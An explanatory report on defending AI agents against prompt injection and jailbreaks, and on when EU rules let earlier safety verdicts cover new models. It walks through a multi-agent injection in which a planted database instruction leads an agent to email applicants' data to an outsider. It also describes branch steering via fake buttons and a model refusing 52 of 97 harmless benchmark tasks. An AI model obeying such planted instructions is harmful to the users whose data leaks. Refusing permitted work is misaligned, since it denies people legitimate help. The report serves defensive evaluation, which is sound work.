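Developers increasingly have one agent pass parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each agent. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where the attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

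Each agent followed its own plan, but the untrusted text became a trusted request when one agent passed it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can use tool results in their requests to one another.

The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of data values. Only the instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data values keep their labels as they pass between agents, so one set of policies can cover the whole system.

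They tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the tools, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents, about nine in total, all did so because untrusted text had become part of a request. The 0% result is good evidence that the new interpreter works as intended on these attacks, but the case for safety with untested models depends on the design. The current software inherits CaMeL's tracking of variables, including the gap that Garby and colleagues found.

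### Usefulness still depends on the model

In the same experiment, five models differed in how well they worked under the restrictions. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
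| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 kept about three-quarters of their usefulness, while the other three kept between a quarter and just over a third. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 are less than ten points apart without CaMeL and more than forty points apart with it, so nobody could have predicted usefulness under the defence from usefulness without it. (Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL.)

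Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write its whole program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs another one and fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already provides for it. The planning model also needs the format of every tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to the tool descriptions. The model that reads untrusted text has an easier task, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a smaller model would be enough.

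The models that gained most in security also lost most in usefulness. Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's usefulness by about 20 points, with no security gain measurable on this static set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe without multi-CaMeL, since a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested. An operator who used multi-CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would be giving up usefulness for protection against attacks outside the benchmark.

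They ran all these tests without security policies, and adding policies would probably have reduced usefulness further. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, describes CaMeL, based on published results, as nearly immune to AgentDojo's attacks, with comparable task performance. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, though, GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of tasks without policies and MiMo-v2.5 completed 70.8%, and both fell to 37.5% with policies. There are only 16 different tasks, so these figures are uncertain by more than 20 points either way. But TypeGuard, a separate system with similar policies, showed the same pattern on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, completing 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

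Some of this loss is unavoidable, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data in ways that a secure policy forbids. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who deliberately restrict agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) accepts that agents with information-flow control compare poorly when judged only on usefulness, and proposes measuring their autonomy as well.

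### Agents that use a screen or a command line

CaMeL's policies work best when each tool has a clear meaning. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on a screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious website. For this reason, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the policies when it adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

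The planning model writes a program that covers the situations it expects to meet, such as a pop-up that might appear. These programs contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved the performance of some smaller open models by up to 19%, so whether the design helps or hurts performance depends on the model.

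An attacker can't add an action to such a program but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, a fake button may lead the agent to click on an advertisement instead of closing a pop-up. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to reduce it by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by using a second model as a check, but both methods can fail, so the guarantee doesn't cover where the agent clicks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that also restricts what each branch may do, including which web requests it may send.

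Agents that write code raise a similar difficulty. In the INFUSE benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents a single tool, a command line, for reading files, installing software and contacting other computers. A policy for that tool would have to depend on what each command does, which is much harder to determine than the recipient of an email.

### A fixed filter on the model's answers

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues tested a much simpler defence of this kind, a filter that blocks any answer containing text from the secret prompt. Nothing leaked in what they report as 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. All three models that the team tested without a defence leaked their secrets.

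Deep and colleagues tested the filter only with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters turned off. They call their filter model-independent. For exact copies of the secrets, this is justified without tests on other models, because a correct search for a fixed string gives the same result whichever model wrote the answer.

Zero leaks is a less impressive result than the number of attacks suggests, because the filter and the scoring program check for nearly the same thing. The scoring program counted a leak if an answer contained the assistant's name, any of three secrets, or at least seven consecutive words from the prompt. The filter would have blocked almost any such answer. It did prevent some leaks, since 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something when Deep and colleagues removed it from a combination of defences.

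Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret that the model reworded, encoded or spelled out one character at a time. Some models may well disclose secrets in these ways more often than others, so the filter's protection against disclosure in general has not been shown to extend to untested models. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is safer because a model cannot reveal a password it never received.

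### SmoothLLM's premise about the model

A mathematical guarantee can also depend on an assumption about how models behave. In 2023, Robey and colleagues gave a guarantee for SmoothLLM, which takes a majority vote over altered copies of a request. The guarantee assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails once at least k of its characters have changed. This assumption was reasonable at the time, because the best-known automated attacks added strings of odd characters that stopped working after small changes.

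If each changed copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that at least half of N copies defeat it is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

where the sum runs over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies, a value of 0.8 for α gives a 99% chance of stopping the attack. A value of 0.3 gives only 8%, which is worse than using a single copy. The formula is correct in both cases, but α depends on the attack and on how the protected model reads damaged text.

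Attacks written in ordinary sentences, such as those from PAIR, can work even after a few letters change, because a capable model can still understand them. SmoothLLM raised attack success on the Gemini models in PandaGuard, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, since nobody had shown that its premise held for those attacks on those models. Applying SmoothLLM's guarantee to a new model therefore requires testing how small changes affect attacks on that model. The premises of CaMeL's guarantee concern the request, the policies and the software, which an engineer can examine before choosing a model.

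### Why harmful text is harder to block

A program can check a tool call against a rule because the call has a name, a recipient and perhaps an amount. But whether text is harmful depends on its meaning, and the same instructions for making a weapon could appear in countless wordings, languages and codes. Recognising them all requires something that understands text. In practice, that means another model, which has the weaknesses of learned filters described earlier.

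Labels that record where data came from don't help either. In a jailbreak, there may be no untrusted source to label, because the request comes from the user, whom CaMeL trusts, and the harmful knowledge comes from the model's own training. Even in a prompt injection, the harm may occur after the agent has finished. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary could repeat a hidden instruction to a person, who might then carry it out.

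Engineers can still block harms that require a further step by a machine. If a model writes malicious code, for example, the system can either refuse to run it or run it where it can't reach anything valuable. Engineers can also limit what the model may say. A bank's assistant that can only choose among 200 approved replies won't explain how to make a weapon, whichever model makes the choice, but it also can't answer questions the bank didn't foresee.

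## When developers and rules let an old verdict cover a new model

Engineers can justify few defences from their design alone, so most verdicts rest on tests of a particular model. Developers keep replacing that model with slightly different ones, and each time someone must decide which old tests still count. The European Union has a written rule for part of this decision.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

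The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, explains how. Companies sign it voluntarily, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, expects regulators to presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

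Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, allow a provider to compare a new model with an older "safe reference model". The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. An older model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

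1. It went on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, has received the provider's report on it.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The chapter assumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
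3. The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it also meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could come about.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
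3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safety measures or affordances (such as access to tools) that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. Each comparison covers only one version of each model, so a version with extra tools or weaker safeguards needs a separate comparison. This affects trusted-access programmes, in which vetted users may get a less restricted model. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that risk evaluations cover these programmes less consistently than ordinary releases.

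A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The benchmark condition reduces the risk, because a leading model released in late 2026 is very unlikely to score as low as a model that old. A provider could still use an old, unassessed model as the reference for a new model of modest ability.

### The duties that fall away

When a model qualifies, its provider doesn't need independent evaluators to test it before release. The provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Both exemptions apply only to the risks for which the model qualifies. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip publishing a summary of its report and making the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

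Despite these exemptions, the provider must still evaluate the model and check how well its safeguards withstand attack, although a general provision lets providers avoid repeating parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The category therefore mainly removes outside checks on the provider's judgement that the old verdict still holds.

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a table comparing developers' practices with the Code, describes the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe". The Code requires less than proof, since a provider only has to make the comparison, find no reasonable grounds for concern and justify its conclusion in its report to the AI Office. The provider needn't publish a summary, so outsiders may never learn that it relied on a verdict about an older model. CSET criticises the Code for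 requiring so little publication. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify their evaluation results.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the category as a broad clause that helps keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. If regulators and outside testers have limited time, they can reasonably spend less of it on a model that adds no risk beyond that of models already on the market.

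The rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. The European Commission's page on the Code mentions no revision. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, is best known for postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The important change for providers is that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in one set the Commission asked about independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, the two areas in which a provider gets the largest exemptions for a similarly safe model.

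### Two invented successors

Suppose a provider has a chat model, R, that writes from left to right. R has safety training and an input filter, and the provider's full assessment found its risk of enabling cyberattacks acceptable. The provider then builds two successors that keep the same filter. One is R with a few days of extra training on customer-service conversations. The other is a diffusion model, which fills in its answers in parallel.

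| Condition | Small update | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario for the harm | Unchanged | Probably the same harm, perhaps through a new kind of attack |
| Benchmark score (R has 48%) | 49% | 48% |
| Architecture | Same as R | Different from R |
| Safety measures | Same filter, and safety training that the extra training may have altered | Same filter, and safety training run again on a new model |

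The diffusion model scores slightly higher on the benchmark, at 49% against 48%. If the benchmark has 500 questions and errors on the two models are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points lower to 7 points higher, so the provider can't conclude from this that the update is no more capable than R. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would usually narrow the interval, but the provider would still have to decide how large a difference counts as negligible.

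Capability benchmarks also don't measure how well a defence works. Two models can score the same on a test of hacking knowledge even if far more attackers get that knowledge from one than from the other.

The two successors do differ in architecture. The provider knows that the diffusion model's architecture differs from R's, so it has to ask whether the difference could materially increase the risk. It now has reason to think so, because in tests, refusal training on an open diffusion model did little to stop an attack designed for such models. Before those tests, a provider could honestly have said it foresaw no increase. The same model could therefore have qualified one year and not the next, even though neither the model nor the rule had changed.

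The condition also gives a provider some reason not to look for differences that matter, since a provider that never attacks its new model will know of fewer of them. The required safety margin should offset this, but the chapter doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

The small update would probably qualify, and that may be a mistake. Elsewhere, the chapter lists further training after the main run as a change that can undermine an earlier justification. If the customer-service conversations made the model more eager to comply, the attack success rate could rise from 3% to 15% without changing any capability score. A comparison of how the two models answer ordinary questions could also miss this, so the provider would have to attack the updated model to find out.

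### Updates that add up

Suppose each update to R raises the attack success rate by one percentage point, starting from 3%, and the standard allows at most 10%. No single update looks like a material change, but the eighth takes the rate to 11%. A provider that compares each version only with the one before could miss the problem.

The chapter doesn't clearly prevent this. A reference model released since the chapter came out must have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that skipped parts under an exemption counts as having completed it. A cautious provider would compare every update with the last version that completed every part, including the external tests.

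A reference model can also lose its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risk is unacceptable. A provider relying on it then has up to six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Attackers can copy a published method in much less time. But the provider's other duties still apply during those months, including reassessing a model when the justification for its safety no longer holds.

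### A safety case for reusing a defence's results

The EU rule is based on comparing whole models. To reuse the tests of one defence, a developer needs a more specific argument. It can present this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which step is weakest. In its reports under the Code, a provider must similarly justify in detail why it accepts the risks, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

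Take the claim that, in a public chat service, attackers with a given budget get harmful answers from R in at most 5% of attempts when its input filter is in place. To apply the same claim to a successor, the developer needs five premises:

1. The filter is the same component, with the same version, settings and place in the system.
2. The successor is about as capable as R.
3. The successor accepts no new kinds of input and has no new tools.
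4. Attackers are no stronger than those in the original test.
5. If one of these premises is wrong, monitoring will reveal it soon enough to limit the harm.

An engineer can check whether the filter is the same by comparing files and settings. Safety training can't meet the premise that the defence is the same for the diffusion model, because the training produces new weights. It only partly meets the premise for the small update, because the extra training changed the weights that the old safety training had set.

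A more capable model may understand encoded requests that the filter can't read, which raises the attack success rate. It may also give more dangerous help when an attack succeeds. A filter that lets through 5% of attacks may be acceptable if the model's answers add little to what a search engine provides, but not if they would let a beginner attack a power grid.

A developer can usually check the system's specification for new inputs and tools. The check has to cover the whole product as well as the model, because another team may connect the model to email or a payment service months after its release.

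The premise about attackers can fail even if nobody changes the model. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a 31% success rate when the attacker and its target both score 62% on a test, and 68% when the attacker scores 80% and the target still scores 62%. The exact figures won't apply to this filter, but attackers can switch to better models too. If they do, last year's verdict may be out of date even for the model that the developer tested.

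Monitoring has to catch failures that the filter misses. A developer that searches its records with the same filter will miss the attacks that got through the first time. A random sample avoids this problem but may have to be large. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a successful attack, and reviewers recognise every attack they read, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one by reading 10,000 conversations at random and need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

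The AI Office has encouraged this use of post-release data. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office presented ways records of real use can complement pre-release tests at a meeting of signatories in July 2026. But monitoring may become less reliable with new models. In November, Uuk relayed a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. For example, a developer whose old safety case relied on reading a model's written reasoning would have to check that the successor's reasoning is still as informative.

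If a developer is 95% sure of each of five premises, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 77% sure that all of them hold.

For the diffusion model, the developer could reuse the filter's results on a static attack set as an upper limit on how many of those attacks succeed, but not the results of adaptive attacks or of any test of R's safety training. The case for reusing old results is stronger for the small update, but the developer would still need some evidence that the extra training left the model's refusals intact.

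### What should trigger a new test

Under the Code, a provider has to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, and the update requires a new full assessment. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

- one of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about;
- the model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
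- people use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- something has undermined earlier evaluations, or the methods for evaluating models have materially improved.

The last example would cover a new kind of attack that breaks a defence on models similar to the one in question. The chapter counts safe reference models as similar models, so an incident involving R can be grounds for reassessing its successors. A provider that relies on a good verdict on R to support a later model therefore also has to consider problems found in R.

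If a deliberate change triggers a new assessment, the provider must finish it before releasing the changed model. For other triggers, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. Providers also commit to lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance. These can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access.

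A lighter test can be small and still catch a large failure. Suppose 3% of attacks succeeded against R, and the developer wants to know if the rate on an update has reached 10%. It runs 200 independent attacks, prepared afresh on the update by the same method as before, and orders a full retest if 11 or more succeed. The chance of ordering a retest is about 4% if the rate is still 3%, and about 99% if it has risen to 10%. The same test would often miss a rise to 5%, so a developer with many updates would need to pool results or run a larger test from time to time.

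### Whether a retest is worth its cost

Frequent updates don't leave enough time for a full test of each one. Under the Code, giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A provider that released an update every four weeks would finish testing each one just as the next was due. Delay can also make users less safe. If a developer retrains a model to remove a weakness that attackers are already exploiting, four weeks of testing keeps the vulnerable version in use for four more weeks.

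Qualified evaluators are also so scarce that the Code provides for companies that search for them and find none. Testing routine updates leaves evaluators less time to test new kinds of model, for which an old verdict is more likely to be wrong.

The case for retesting depends on how likely the old verdict is to be wrong and how much harm would follow. Suppose a retest costs €200,000 and would catch any failure, while an uncaught failure would cause €20 million of harm. The retest is then worth its cost if the chance of a failure is above 1%. A developer might argue that the chance is lower than that for the small update, but could hardly argue this for the diffusion model.

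The provider may reach a different answer, because other people bear much of the harm. If the provider would bear only a tenth of the €20 million, retesting saves it money only when the chance of failure is above 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, the provider saves money by reusing the old verdict, even though retesting would be better for everyone else.

Outsiders therefore have reason to examine the decision to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that such decisions shape how safe a model is, but that nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code addresses the conflict of interest inside the company. A provider can meet the Code's requirements on responsibility partly by assigning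 risk assessment to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. That executive has less reason to hurry a release, but still works for the company that wants to release the model.
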